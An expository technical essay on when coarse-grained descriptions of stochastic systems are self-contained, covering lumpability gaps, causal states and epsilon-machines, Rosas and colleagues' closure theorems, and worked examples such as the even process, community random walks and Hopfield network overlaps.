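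Slowness helps, but knowing that a chain is nearly decomposable doesn't by itself justify a tighter error bound. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* proves that, with one standard reduction method, such a chain can have an error exactly as large as the general bound allows.

### Estimating the gap from data

A researcher who estimates the transition probabilities will nearly always find a gap, even when the true gap is zero, because the calculation counts chance differences between states as information.

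For a finite-state chain, standard large-sample statistics gives an average false gap of about d/(2N ln 2) bits, where N is the number of observed transitions and d is the number of separate equalities that exact lumpability requires. In the earlier example of 100 states in 10 blocks, d is 810. Even after 100,000 transitions, a perfectly lumpable chain of this size would show an average gap of about 0.006 bits, more than three times the real gap in the perturbed three-state chain.

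The three-state chain is much easier, because merging a and b requires only one equality. A researcher would still need about 3,300 transitions for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. A sensible check is to shuffle the states at random within each block, so that they carry no extra information, and see how large a gap the same calculation produces.

Counting transitions won't work for a neural network with thousands of continuous activations, because the same micro-state almost never recurs. The researcher can instead train one predictor on the coarse feature and another on all the activations, then compare their accuracy on new data. If the second predictor is badly trained, it may miss information in the activations and make the feature look more closed than it is, so finding no gap is weak evidence of closure. A clear improvement from using the activations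 is stronger evidence against closure, provided the feature-only predictor is as good as it can be.

The gap also depends on the time step. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) writes the measure as the information that the present micro-state gives about the macro-state τ steps later, once the present macro-state is known. In the two rooms, a lag of 1 gives a gap of 0.005 bits, and a lag of 10 gives less than a tenth of that. But a small gap at a long lag can be misleading. After 1,000 ticks, the walker is almost equally likely to be in either room wherever it started, so the gap is practically zero only because the present state gives almost no information about the later room. A reported gap therefore means little without the lag and the amount of information that the coarse description itself provides.

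For continuous features, the result also depends on where the researcher divides them. *Closure measures for coarse-graining of the tent map* (2014) studies this for several measures of closure. It uses the tent map, a simple chaotic rule that doubles a number x between 0 and 1 if x is below 1/2 and otherwise replaces it with 2(1 − x). An observer records only whether x is above or below some threshold.

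With a threshold of 1/2 and a random starting point, the record looks like a series of fair coin tosses. With a threshold of 2/3, "above" never occurs twice in a row. Both records are Markov chains, but neither is closed, because the exact value of x always determines the next symbol. The lumping gap is 1 bit in the first case and 2/3 of a bit in the second, so descriptions of the same rule can be more or less closed depending on the threshold.

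Dividing a network feature more finely makes the exact position of each division matter less, but it also adds more probabilities to estimate, which increases the false gap.

### Adding variables until the description closes

*Mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks* (Ward, Timár and Simon, 2025) gives an example of an epidemic among three people in a row, in which each person can infect only their neighbours. The number of infected people is not a closed description, because a single infected person can infect two others from the middle but only one from either end. A model that weights the three positions equally would use an infection rate 4/3 times that of a single pair of neighbours, which is wrong for every position. When a description isn't closed, an analyst can add to it.

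The remedy is to record whether the person in the middle is infected and, separately, how many of the people at the ends are infected. This description has six states, compared with four for the simple count and eight for the full system. It is exactly closed because the people at the ends are interchangeable.

In larger systems, the missing variables may be much harder to guess, and researchers have begun to train neural networks to find them. *Scalable learning of macroscopic stochastic dynamics* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of a magnet. In the Curie–Weiss model, every spin interacts equally with every other. Because of this symmetry, the magnetisation (the average of all the spins) is closed, as the number of molecules was in the gas.

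In the two-dimensional Ising model, spins sit on a square grid and interact only with their neighbours, so their arrangement matters, as it did for the ring of six spins. A few down spins tend to flip back quickly if they are scattered and to persist if they form a compact patch, but the magnetisation is the same in both cases.

Chen and colleagues therefore track four numbers. They choose two themselves, the magnetisation and the density of domain walls, which is the fraction of neighbouring pairs of spins that differ. The other two come from an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses the arrangement of spins into a few numbers and the other is trained to reconstruct the arrangement from them. Another pair of networks learns how the four numbers change over time, including the random part of the change.

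The method needs detailed simulations only of small systems. In one test, Chen and colleagues simulated patches of 16 × 16 spins and used what the networks learned to predict larger grids. They set the temperature very close to the critical point, where the magnet loses its long-range order and small-scale errors could easily have spoiled the result. In theory, the magnetisation there falls with grid width L as L^−0.125, and their model gave an exponent of −0.129. For the magnetic susceptibility, which measures how strongly the magnet responds to a field, the exponent should be 1.75, and the model gave 1.67.

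These are good forecasts, but they don't show that the four variables are exactly closed. Chen and colleagues train the autoencoder to reconstruct the spins, not to make the dynamics closed, and they choose in advance to have it produce two extra variables. Han, Chen and Li (2026), in *Learning Permutation-invariant Macroscopic Dynamics*, point out that a closure method doesn't in principle have to reconstruct the full state. Reconstruction is a convenient way to make the variables carry information about the full state.

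Han and colleagues extend the approach to particles that have no natural order, such as the molecules of a fluid. Their network reconstructs a smoothed map of where the particles are instead of a list of positions. The researcher also chooses how much to smooth the map, and more smoothing discards more local detail.

Closure also doesn't single out the individual variables that such a network finds. At most, it picks out the set as a whole. If four numbers form a closed description, so does any reversible mixture of them, because each set can be calculated from the other. For example, one training run might produce the variables u and v, and another u + v and u − v. Both runs would have found the same closed description, but a researcher who compared the variables one by one might conclude that they disagreed.

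### What remains for the analyst to choose

Anyone who calls a description "nearly closed" has to choose how much error to tolerate, how far ahead to predict and how much weight to give each state. For a neural network, the weight given to each state usually comes from the data the researcher runs the network on. A feature could therefore be nearly closed on ordinary photographs but far from closed on images designed to fool the network.

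Analysts can't make these choices from the lumping gap alone, because pure noise and constant labels also have a gap of zero. They have to weigh the gap against how much information a description provides.

Closure is therefore a matter of degree, but naturalness need not depend only on the analyst's taste, because the same description can be best under a wide range of tolerances and weights. In the two-room house, everything except the room fades within a few ticks, so any feature of the walker that predicts its position 50 ticks ahead does so almost entirely by revealing which room it is in. Analysts with quite different tolerances and weights would all choose the room to predict between about ten and a few hundred ticks ahead. They would agree because of a property of the house, the large difference between its fast and slow timescales.

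Other systems, such as those with processes at every speed, may have no such break, and each additional variable may improve the forecast a little. Fornace and Lindsey's bounds still apply, so a small model can be accurate even though no particular number of states stands out. An accurate model may still be hard to understand. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* considers reductions in which every original state can belong to every coarse state with a positive or negative weight, and the coarse states have no intuitive meaning.

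A small gap means that a description loses little, but many neighbouring descriptions may lose just as little. This makes it harder to claim that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. Anyone who claims that a learned feature is natural in this sense should also show that the alternatives do clearly worse, and over what range of tolerances, horizons and weights.

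## Causal states and epsilon-machines: the smallest description that predicts

Many descriptions of the same system can pass a lumpability test, and the test gives no reason to prefer one of them. Causal-state theory, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, leads to a single description. The analyst starts from a record of observations instead of a known chain, and looks for the least information about past observations needed to predict future ones as well as possible.

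Two pasts are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for the future:

P(future | past) = P(future | past′), for futures of every length.

Each class of equivalent pasts is a causal state, and an observer who knows the class needs nothing else from the record to predict the future. The causal states and the transitions between them make up the epsilon-machine. The word "causal" is stronger than the definition justifies. In *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, Shalizi and Shalizi (2014) say it isn't clear that these states are causes in any strong sense, but they keep the name because the alternatives are more awkward.

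### The even process, step by step

The even process is a random series of 0s and 1s in which every unbroken block of 1s has even length. After a 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is a 1, the block has odd length, so another 1 must follow. After that second 1, the length is even, and 0 and 1 are equally likely again.

A past that ends in 011 therefore gives the same forecast, for the whole future, as one that ends in 0. So does a past that ends in 01111. Pasts that end in 01 or 0111 share a different forecast, in which the next symbol is certain to be 1. This leaves two causal states:

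| Causal state | If the next symbol is 0 | If the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | probability 1/2, stays in Even | probability 1/2, moves to Odd |
| Odd | never happens | probability 1, moves to Even |

The process moves from Even to Odd half the time and always comes straight back, so it spends 2/3 of its time in Even and 1/3 in Odd. The entropy of these two probabilities is 0.918 bits. This is the statistical complexity of the process, the average amount of memory that an optimal predictor needs. The next symbol is a fair toss in Even and certain in Odd, so an optimal predictor faces 2/3 of a bit of uncertainty per symbol. (Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, print 0.918 for this figure too, but their own formula gives 2/3.)

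No finite window of recent symbols can replace the two states. If the window contains a 0, the observer can work out the state by counting the 1s since then. If it contains only 1s, the observer can't tell whether the window began at the start of a pair or in the middle of one. The probability of being in Even is then 2/3 for a window of even length and 1/2 for one of odd length, however long the window is. Longer windows leave the state uncertain less often, since a window of ten symbols contains only 1s about 3% of the time and a window of twenty about 0.1% of the time.

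The golden mean process, by comparison, never produces two 0s in a row, and after a 1 it produces either symbol with equal probability. An observer needs only the last symbol to predict optimally, and the two causal states again have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so the statistical complexity is again 0.918 bits. But Barnett and Crutchfield report that its past and future share only 0.25 bits of information, while those of the even process share the full 0.918. An optimal predictor may therefore have to store much more information than the past and future share.

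### Why no smaller predictor exists

In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) prove three main results about causal states. They assume a stationary process with discrete values and discrete time steps, exactly known probabilities, and forecasts that use only the record's own past. They compare the causal states with every other way of sorting pasts into classes.

The first result, called sufficiency, is that no other way of sorting pasts into classes predicts the future better than causal states do. Any class is computed from the past, so it can't contain more information about the future than the whole past does. The causal state gives the same forecast as the whole past, so it reaches this limit.

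Minimality means that no equally good predictor has a lower entropy. If a class mixed pasts from two causal states, its forecast would be an average of their forecasts, which is more uncertain than the separate forecasts are on average. For example, sorting the pasts of the even process by their last symbol also gives an entropy of 0.918 bits, but pasts that end in 1 are equally likely to be in Even and Odd, so the uncertainty about the next symbol rises from 0.667 to 0.874 bits.

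Any other partition that predicts optimally must therefore subdivide the causal states, which can't lower the entropy. For example, splitting Even according to whether the last symbol was 0 or 1 gives three equally likely classes, which take 1.585 bits of memory and predict no better than the original two causal states.

The same argument shows that the causal states are unique. The entropy of an optimal rival equals the statistical complexity plus the uncertainty about the rival's class given the causal state. If the rival's entropy is no larger than the statistical complexity, this second term must be zero, so the rival's classes match the causal states one to one, except on pasts that have zero probability. Learners may still arrive at different classes, since a learner can predict perfectly without using the smallest predictor.

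Causal states are the smallest description among the ways of sorting observed pasts into classes that predict futures of every length as well as the whole past does. Size here means the entropy of the classes. The theorems don't cover the length of the program that does the sorting or the time it takes to run.

Short forecasts can also need less memory. The repeating cycle 0, 0, 1, 1 has four causal states and takes 2 bits, but one bit is enough to specify the next symbol. That bit isn't enough to predict the symbol after it, because a coming 0 may or may not be followed by another 0. Shalizi and Shalizi use the result that a description predicts the entire future optimally if it predicts the next symbol optimally and can be updated using only its current value and the next symbol. Barnett and Crutchfield call a model "unifilar" if its present state and the next symbol determine its next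 state. The epsilon-machine is the smallest unifilar model of a process.

### Grouping histories instead of states

Merging the states of a Markov chain usually destroys the Markov property. Causal states, which group histories, always form a Markov chain, even when the record doesn't. This is because the current causal state determines the probabilities of the next symbol, and the current state and next symbol together determine the next state. But the analyst can't choose the number of causal states.

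The criteria for merging states also differ. If an observer records the full state of a Markov chain, two of its states belong to the same causal state only when their entire rows of transition probabilities match. Lumping requires only that their total probabilities of moving into each block match. In the first three-state chain, a and b both moved to c with probability 0.2, so an analyst can lump them. But they are separate causal states of the full record, because a is much more likely than b to lead to a.

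Causal states computed from a coarse record don't show whether that record is closed. The coin machine's display has one causal state and a statistical complexity of zero, but it isn't closed.

Shalizi and Crutchfield also describe causal states as the limit of a sequence of refinements. The analyst groups pasts by their forecasts for the next symbol, then splits those groups by forecasts for the next two symbols, then three, and so on. This resembles partition refinement, except that the analyst chooses what to record instead of choosing the first distinction.

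### When a coarser record needs more memory

The memory needed to predict the gas of two molecules depends on what the observer records. An observer who records the chamber of each molecule needs four causal states and 2 bits of memory. Recording only the number of molecules on the left reduces this to three states and 1.5 bits. But an observer who records only whether the left chamber is empty needs infinitely many causal states, because each further tick that the chamber stays occupied slightly changes the chance that it will empty. The statistical complexity is then about 3.9 bits, nearly twice that of the full record.

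Rosas and colleagues construct an even simpler case, their Counterexample 1. These probabilities satisfy its conditions:

| From | to a | to b | to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| b | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| c | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

States a and b have identical rows, so the full process has only two causal states, {a, b} and {c}. It spends half its time in each, which makes the statistical complexity exactly 1 bit.

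Now suppose the observer sees A when the chain is in a, and B when it is in b or c. The probability that the next symbol is A is 1/2 just after an A, 3/8 after one B, 3/10 after two, and about 0.27 after three. Because c never leads to b, a longer run of Bs makes it more likely that the chain is in c, and the probability keeps falling towards 1/4 without reaching it. Each run length is therefore a separate causal state, so there are infinitely many, and the statistical complexity rises to about 2.9 bits.

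The problem is that the coarse-graining separates a from b, which have the same future, and merges b with c, which have different futures. A network feature could have a complicated epsilon-machine for the same reason, even if the process behind it were simple. Discarding detail makes a description simpler to state but can make its own future harder to predict.

### A smaller model that generates but doesn't predict

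Three hidden states can generate the record of As and Bs, but predicting it optimally takes infinitely many. The gap is even easier to see in a process that *Structure or Noise?* (Still and Crutchfield, 2007) calls the simple nondeterministic source.

A machine with two hidden states can produce it. In the first state, the machine always displays a 1, then stays or moves to the second state with equal probability. In the second state, it either displays a 1 and stays or displays a 0 and returns to the first, again with equal probability. It spends half its time in each state, so running it takes 1 bit of memory.

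An observer who sees a 0 knows that the machine has returned to the first state. After one 1, the probability that it is in the second state is 1/2. After two 1s it is 2/3, and after n 1s it is n/(n + 1). The probability that the next symbol is a 0 is half of that, so it differs for every n. There are therefore infinitely many causal states, and Still and Crutchfield give the statistical complexity as 2.71 bits.

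The two-state machine can be smaller because it isn't unifilar. When it displays a 1 in the first state, the symbol doesn't determine which state comes next. The machine needs only its current state to run, but an observer predicting its output has to track the probability of each state. These probabilities are the observer's belief state, which researchers have since looked for inside transformers, the networks behind most language models.

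The theorems therefore don't show that the epsilon-machine is the smallest model that could have produced the data. They also don't guarantee that anyone could write it down, because, as Shalizi and Crutchfield note, the causal states can form a continuum or a fractal set such as the Cantor set.

### Approximate causal states and levels of abstraction

Most of the infinitely many states in the last example make little difference to prediction. The chance of a 0 is 0.45 after ten 1s and 0.48 after twenty, so a predictor that treated these pasts alike would be only slightly less accurate.

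Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, turn this into a method. They look for model states R that maximise

I(R; future) − λ I(past; R).

The first term is the information the states give about the future, and the second is the memory they use, with λ as the penalty per bit of memory. The method can assign a past to several states with different probabilities. It favours states whose forecasts are close to the forecast from that past, and does so more strongly as λ falls.

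When the penalty on memory, λ, is large, the method puts all pasts in effectively one state. As λ falls, this state splits, and its parts may split again. Still and colleagues prove that the causal states emerge as λ approaches zero. At exactly zero, any subdivision of the causal states would score equally well, so the method needs some penalty on memory, however small, to select the smallest optimal predictor.

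For the simple nondeterministic source, Still and Crutchfield used pasts of five symbols and futures of two. At these lengths there are six causal states, and the best smaller models do almost as well:

| States | Memory (bits) | Share of predictive information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 91% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 98% |
| 4 | 1.92 | 99.5% |

Still and Crutchfield suggest that three states are a good compromise, because smaller models lose accuracy quickly and larger ones gain little.

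Other processes can't be approximated well with much less memory. In the cycle 0, 0, 1, 1, each bit of predictive information requires one bit of memory, and the best two-state model records only whether the next two symbols match. Another process repeats two random bits followed by a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. With pasts of three symbols and futures of two, this process has eight causal states. A four-state model needs about a third of the memory but keeps only half of the predictive information.

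These series of models are a reasonable way to formalize levels of abstraction. A sharp bend in the trade-off would give different analysts a reason to stop at the same level, as the slow movement between rooms did for the walker in the house. But the bend depends on the lengths of past and future the analyst chooses. Still and colleagues also call the linear trade-off an ad hoc assumption, although they argue that recovering the causal states does much to justify it.

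A more serious problem for self-contained descriptions is that the formula rewards only good forecasts and doesn't require the next model state to follow from the present one and the next symbol. A level found this way can summarize the past very well without having workable dynamics of its own.

### Reconstructing the states from data

In practice, the analyst doesn't know the exact probabilities and must estimate the causal states from a record of observed symbols. Shalizi and Shalizi's algorithm for this, Causal-State Splitting Reconstruction (CSSR), starts with a single state, as if every symbol were independent of the past, and adds states only when a statistical test rejects the existing ones.

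On the even process, the single state predicts a 0 with probability 1/3. With one symbol of history, the probability of a 0 is 1/2 after a 0 and 1/4 after a 1, so the algorithm creates new states. With two symbols, the probability of a 0 after 01 is zero. With three, 011 gives the same forecast as 0, so the algorithm puts the two histories in the same state.

The remaining histories contain only 1s, and their forecasts alternate between 1/4 and 1/3. They belong to transient states, which describe an observer who hasn't yet seen a 0. The algorithm removes these states, then splits any remaining state whose histories lead to different states after the same symbol. It repeats the splitting until the model is unifilar. In simulations of the even process, Shalizi and Shalizi found that CSSR could recover the correct states and transitions.

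They prove that the probability of sorting any history wrongly goes to zero as the record grows, if the process has finitely many causal states and its forecasting rules don't change over time. Each state must also contain a finite history that identifies it and is no longer than the longest history the algorithm examines. The proof therefore doesn't cover the simple nondeterministic source or the empty-or-occupied record of the gas.

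The amount of data is a tighter limit. The longest history the algorithm can use grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations. By Shalizi and Shalizi's conservative rule, a million binary symbols support histories of about 20 symbols. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read), a trillion observations would support histories of only two tokens. The true limit is higher for predictable text but still grows logarithmically. Rosas and colleagues name the difficulty of estimating large epsilon-machines as the main obstacle to applying their theory to big systems.

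Small samples also make extra states look useful, just as they create false lumping gaps. Still and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the expected false information, which is about

(F − 1)K / (2M ln 2) bits

for F possible futures, K states and M observations. They tested this on records of only 100 symbols, with pasts of three symbols and futures of two, so that each additional state had to add more than about 0.02 bits to be worthwhile. The corrected method chose two states for the golden mean process and three for the even process. The third was the transient state for a past of three 1s, where the observer can't yet tell even from odd.

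### Processes with inputs

Barnett and Crutchfield extend the theory from systems that are only observed to systems that respond to inputs, such as a machine with buttons or an environment in which someone acts. A past is now a record of both inputs and outputs, and two pasts are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for future outputs under every possible series of future inputs. Barnett and Crutchfield show that the resulting model, the epsilon-transducer, has the same kind of optimality as the epsilon-machine, in that it is the unique smallest unifilar model that predicts the outputs as well as possible.

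One of their examples is a device that outputs a 1 only when its present and previous inputs are both 0. It has two causal states, because an observer has to remember the previous input. The amount of memory needed depends on the inputs. If the inputs are fair coin tosses, both states are equally common and the statistical complexity is 1 bit. If every input is a 1, the device stays in one state and the complexity is zero.

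Barnett and Crutchfield remove this dependence by taking the largest complexity that any input process can produce. But someone learning the device from data doesn't get that maximum automatically. If the inputs were all 1s, the outputs would all be 0s, and nothing in the record would distinguish the device from one that always outputs a 0.

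## Three kinds of closure and how they relate to lumpability

Lumpability starts from a chain whose states the analyst already knows, while causal states are built from a record of observations. Rosas and colleagues join the two theories by building two predictors of the macro-process, one from its own past and one from the micro-process's past, and comparing them state by state.

### Predicting the macro-process from below

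Two micro pasts belong to the same class if they give the same probabilities for the future of the macro-process:

P(future of Z | past of X) = P(future of Z | past′ of X), for futures of every length.

These classes and the transitions between them make up the upsilon-machine. Unlike the epsilon-machine of X, it leaves out any micro difference that never affects Z. Rosas and colleagues prove that the upsilon-machine is the coarsest summary of the micro past that predicts the macro future as well as the whole micro past does.

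In the gas of two molecules, suppose again that an observer records only whether the left chamber is empty. This gives three different machines:

| Machine | What it predicts | What it uses | States | Memory (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-machine of X | Both positions | Past positions | 4 | 2 |
| Upsilon-machine | Empty or occupied | Past positions | 3 | 1.5 |
| Epsilon-machine of Z | Empty or occupied | Past record | Infinitely many | 3.9 |

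The three states of the upsilon-machine are the possible numbers of molecules on the left. An observer who sees the molecules therefore needs less memory to predict the record than one who sees only the record.

Shalizi and Moore had already described a similar procedure. An observer starts with some measurable variables and, if their history still helps to predict them, adds further variables until it doesn't. For example, a magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on its past exposure to fields, but someone who also measures its present magnetisation can ignore that history. The procedure has a unique coarsest end point, so once the observer has chosen what to predict, the dynamics determine what else the observer must know.

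### Three definitions and two theorems

A macro-process has information closure when its closure gap is zero, which is the sense of "closed" used so far. It has causal closure when the states of its upsilon-machine match those of its epsilon-machine one to one, so that the current state of either machine determines the current state of the other. It has computational closure when its epsilon-machine is a coarse-graining of the epsilon-machine of X, so that the micro causal state determines the macro causal state.

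The first theorem is that information closure and causal closure are equivalent. If the closure gap is zero, a micro past gives the same probabilities for the macro future as the macro past it contains. Two micro pasts are then in the same upsilon class exactly when their macro pasts are in the same causal state. Conversely, if the upsilon classes match the causal states in this way, both machines give the same forecasts, so the gap is zero.

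In practice, it is enough to check the next tick. If the next-tick closure gap is zero at every tick, it is also zero for longer forecasts, because the micro past at a later tick includes the micro past at an earlier one. *Dynamical independence* (Barnett and Seth, 2021) uses this next-tick gap to measure how far a macro-process is from being closed.

The second theorem is that causal closure implies computational closure, provided Z depends only on the present micro-state. Two micro pasts in the same micro causal state give the same probabilities for the whole micro future, and so for the macro future, which is a function of the micro future. The micro causal state therefore determines the upsilon state, which under causal closure matches the macro causal state.

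The condition on Z is necessary. Suppose X is a series of tosses of a biased coin and Z is the number of tosses since the last head. Z is closed, because the earlier tosses reveal nothing more about the next one. But predicting Z requires many causal states, while the tosses themselves have only one, and no coarse-graining can turn one state into many. (Rosas and colleagues use a different example, a record delayed by one tick. That one isn't closed unless X is perfectly predictable, because the micro past already contains the next entry of the delayed record.)

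The converse of the second theorem is false. The coin machine's display, from the section on exact lumpability, is computationally closed but not informationally closed. It is computationally closed because it has only one causal state, and a one-state machine is a coarse-graining of any machine.

### Two orders of work

A coarse-grained description is computationally closed if merging states of the epsilon-machine built from the full data can produce the epsilon-machine built from the coarse-grained data. Coarse-graining can then come before or after building the machine, so the two routes form a commutative diagram.

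For the number of molecules on the left, the first route gives a machine with three states. The second gives a machine with four states, and merging the two states with one molecule on the left produces the same three-state machine. For the empty-or-occupied record, the two routes can't produce the same machine, because the first gives infinitely many states and the second starts with four, which merging can only reduce. Rosas and colleagues compare an epsilon-machine to a scientific theory of the data. At a computationally closed level, a scientist can get the macro theory by simplifying the micro theory, without starting again.

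A second diagram looks similar but concerns change over time. One route takes a step of the micro-process and then coarse-grains the result, while the other coarse-grains first and then applies a macro rule. For a Markov chain, the routes agree from every starting distribution only if the chain is strongly lumpable. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats this agreement as a special case, not as the general definition of coarse-grained dynamics. For the coin machine, the diagram for models commutes but the diagram for time steps does not, so "the diagram commutes" is ambiguous unless the diagram is specified.

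### A cycle that is closed but not lumpable

Suppose a chain starts at random in one of four states and cycles through them in the order a, b, c, d. An observer sees A when the chain is in a or b, and B when it is in c or d. The observations therefore repeat the pattern A, A, B, B.

The next symbol is equally likely to be A or B given only the present symbol. An A is followed by another A if the state is a, and by a B if it is b. The state determines the next symbol, so the lumping gap is 1 bit. But the last two symbols also reveal the state, which is b after AA, c after AB, and so on. The macro past therefore fixes the phase of the cycle, and the closure gap is zero.

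The lumping gap and the closure gap combine in different ways in the examples so far:

| Description | Lumping gap (bits) | Closure gap for the next tick (bits) | Computationally closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of molecules on the left | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Four-state cycle, merged in pairs | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Coin machine's display | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Whether the left chamber is empty | 0.082 | 0.077 | No |

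The cycle's perfect score depends on its perfect regularity. If the chain instead pauses with probability 0.1 at each tick, the observer can lose track of the phase, and the closure gap rises to 0.14 bits, still much smaller than the lumping gap of 0.76 bits.

Earlier authors didn't always separate the two gaps. Pfante, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) compared four ways to define a closed description precisely. *Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (2015) lists them as informational closure, the Markov property and two kinds of commutativity. Informational closure in that list requires the present macro-state to contain everything needed to predict the next one, so the cycle fails. The cycle passes in the framework of Rosas and colleagues, where the prediction can use the whole macro past. Someone testing a network feature should therefore give the predictor the feature's history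 as well as its present value before concluding that the feature isn't closed.

### Lumping causal states instead of raw states

The cycle shows that a closed description needn't be a lumpable partition of the micro-states. But the third theorem shows that if Z is closed and depends only on the present micro-state, its macro causal states form a strongly lumpable partition of the micro causal states.

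By the second theorem, each micro causal state lies inside one macro causal state, so each macro causal state is a block of micro ones. Because Z is closed, all the micro causal states in a block give the same probabilities for the next macro symbol. That symbol and the present macro causal state together determine the next macro causal state. Every micro causal state in the block therefore has the same total probability of moving into each other block, which is the row-sum condition for strong lumpability.

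Conversely, any strongly lumpable partition of the micro causal states gives a closed description, because the causal state contains all the information in the micro past about the future. The formal statement of the theorem assumes that the causal states form an irreducible and aperiodic chain. Computational closure corresponds in the same way to weak lumpability, so it can depend on the starting distribution.

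In the four-state cycle, each micro-state is its own causal state, and the merged record also has four causal states. The corresponding partition puts each micro-state in its own block, so it is lumpable. Merging the states in pairs hides the phase for only one tick, so no information is lost in the long run.

Because of the theorem, an analyst who knows the causal states can also search them for closed levels with existing lumping algorithms, such as partition refinement.

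### Nested levels in a random walk

Rosas and colleagues study a walker on a network of nodes divided into communities, with strong links within communities and weak links between them. At each time step, the walker either stays put or moves along a link chosen with probability proportional to its strength.

Suppose a network has two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20, and every pair of nodes is linked. Links within a community have a weight of 1, and links between communities have a weight of 0.01. Each node in a small community has 9 strong links and 70 weak ones, with a total weight of 9.7. Links to large communities account for 0.6 of that weight, so 6.2% of moves from any node in either small community go to large ones. Similarly, 1.0% of moves from a node in a large community go to small ones.

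The community is a closed description because all nodes in a community have the same total probability of moving to each of the other communities. Community size is a coarser description that is also closed. One can simulate the walk by choosing the size of the next community, then the community, then the node.

These descriptions are closed because the nodes within each community are interchangeable, not because the links between communities are weak. If all links had the same weight, the community would still be closed, but knowing the current community would hardly help predict the next. The spots in the two-room house weren't interchangeable, so the room wasn't exactly closed, even though the walker seldom left it.

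This is another case of symmetry producing a closed level. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) shows that a group of symmetries produces a hierarchy of closed levels. Each subgroup, a subset of the symmetries that is itself a group, gives a level at least as fine as the one the full group gives. Here, swapping nodes within communities gives the community level, and adding swaps between communities of equal size gives the size level.

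### Overlaps in a Hopfield network

The overlaps between a Hopfield network's activity and its stored patterns are closed because of the way Rosas and colleagues set the weights. For n neurons and m patterns p, the weight between neurons i and j is

w(i, j) = (1/n) Σ p(i) p(j), summed over the m patterns.

Each overlap is the sum of p(i)X(i) over all the neurons, divided by n. When neuron j adds up its weighted inputs, the terms regroup into

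input to j = Σ p(j) × overlap with p, again summed over the patterns.

The m overlaps therefore determine every neuron's input. This depends on the weight matrix being a sum of one simple product per pattern. With arbitrary weights, the inputs would generally depend on details of the activity that a few overlaps leave out.

The overlaps are closed as a set, but a single overlap usually isn't closed on its own. Suppose a network stores two patterns that agree on half the neurons, and each neuron's expected next value is tanh(2 × input). If the first overlap is 0.5 and the second is 0, the expected next value of the first is 0.76. If both are 0.5, it is 0.48. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) pointed out that several macro-variables can be more independent of the micro-level together than each is alone.

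A small change in the weights can also break the exact result. Rosas uses the more common version in which neurons have no connection to themselves. Removing these connections subtracts m/n times each neuron's own state from its input, a term that the derivation in the 2025 paper leaves out. With this term included, the overlaps are generally only nearly closed when there are three or more patterns. A finer description is still exactly closed. It groups neurons that have the same value as each other in every pattern and records how many neurons are on in each group.

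Rosas simulates a network with 400 neurons and 24 patterns, so the missing term is 0.06 times the neuron's state and the error is small. The patterns are the letters G, J and R in all their rotations and reflections. A description that ignores rotations gives the letter the network is retrieving and whether it is mirrored, while one that also ignores reflections gives only the letter. Such descriptions predicted their own values 250 steps later much better than random descriptions with the same number of values.

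This is evidence that the symmetric descriptions are useful, but random descriptions are easy to beat. The comparison also measures only how well each description predicts its own future. A direct test of closure would check whether adding information about the individual neurons improves that prediction.

### Noise, copies and conserved quantities

Information closure can't exclude independent noise, as the toy gas showed. Copies cause a different problem. If a bus stop has two displays that always show the same minutes, each is a closed description, so a count of closed descriptions includes both.

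To deal with these cases, Rosas and colleagues arrange descriptions in a lattice, an ordering in which finer descriptions lie below coarser ones. They then replace each closed description with its epsilon-machine. Independent noise and a description that never changes both have one-state machines, so both go to the top of the new lattice, where prediction requires no memory. The two displays have the same causal states at every moment, so they become a single level.

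The new lattice also shows when a closed description only restates the micro-process. The merged record of the four-state cycle has the same four causal states as the cycle, so both are at the same point in the lattice. The number of molecules on the left is at a separate point, between the full gas and the constant description.

But a description can pass this stricter test and still be a poor concept. Rosas and colleagues discuss a ring of black and white cells that follow a simple rule, known as rule 150. A cell becomes black if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are black. Each black cell contributes to three cells, so whether the total number of black cells is odd or even never changes. This parity is closed, and predicting it takes 1 bit of memory, so it isn't trivial. But an observer who can see all the cells except one may have no idea what the parity is. (Under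 a related rule, rule 60, the parity is always even after the first step, so the lattice treats it as trivial.)

*Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) reports a comparable puzzle for a related family of measures, under which the centre of mass of a large group of random walkers counts as emergent and causally decoupled even if the walkers never interact. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines an emergent property as one that the parts of a system lack, and finds it unclear how the three kinds of closure relate to emergence in this sense. The doubt is justified, because the position of a single molecule in the gas is closed but is a property of a part. This doubt matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a description is self-contained.

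### How many closed levels remain

Removing noise and copies may still leave a huge number of levels. In the network of five communities, an observer can divide the nodes of each community into arbitrary groups and record which group the walker is in. There are more than 10⁵¹ such descriptions, and all of them are strongly lumpable because nodes in the same community are interchangeable. Unless the walker is exactly as likely to stay put as to move to any one neighbour in its community, they all have different causal states, so the lattice of epsilon-machines still contains them all.

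Barnett and Seth find something similar in linear systems, where each variable's next value is a weighted sum of all the present values plus noise. They expect such systems to have closed summaries of every size, apart from exceptional cases and cases where the only solutions involve complex numbers. This is because certain weighted sums of the variables, given by eigenvectors, each depend only on their own previous value and noise. A system with ten variables and ten distinct real eigenvalues has ten such sums. Any selection of them is also closed, which gives 1,022 levels between the full system and the constant description. These levels are numerous, but they are discrete, as Erik and colleagues' version of the natural abstraction hypothesis requires. If the next values also depend on those from two ticks ago, Barnett and Seth expect no exactly closed linear summary.

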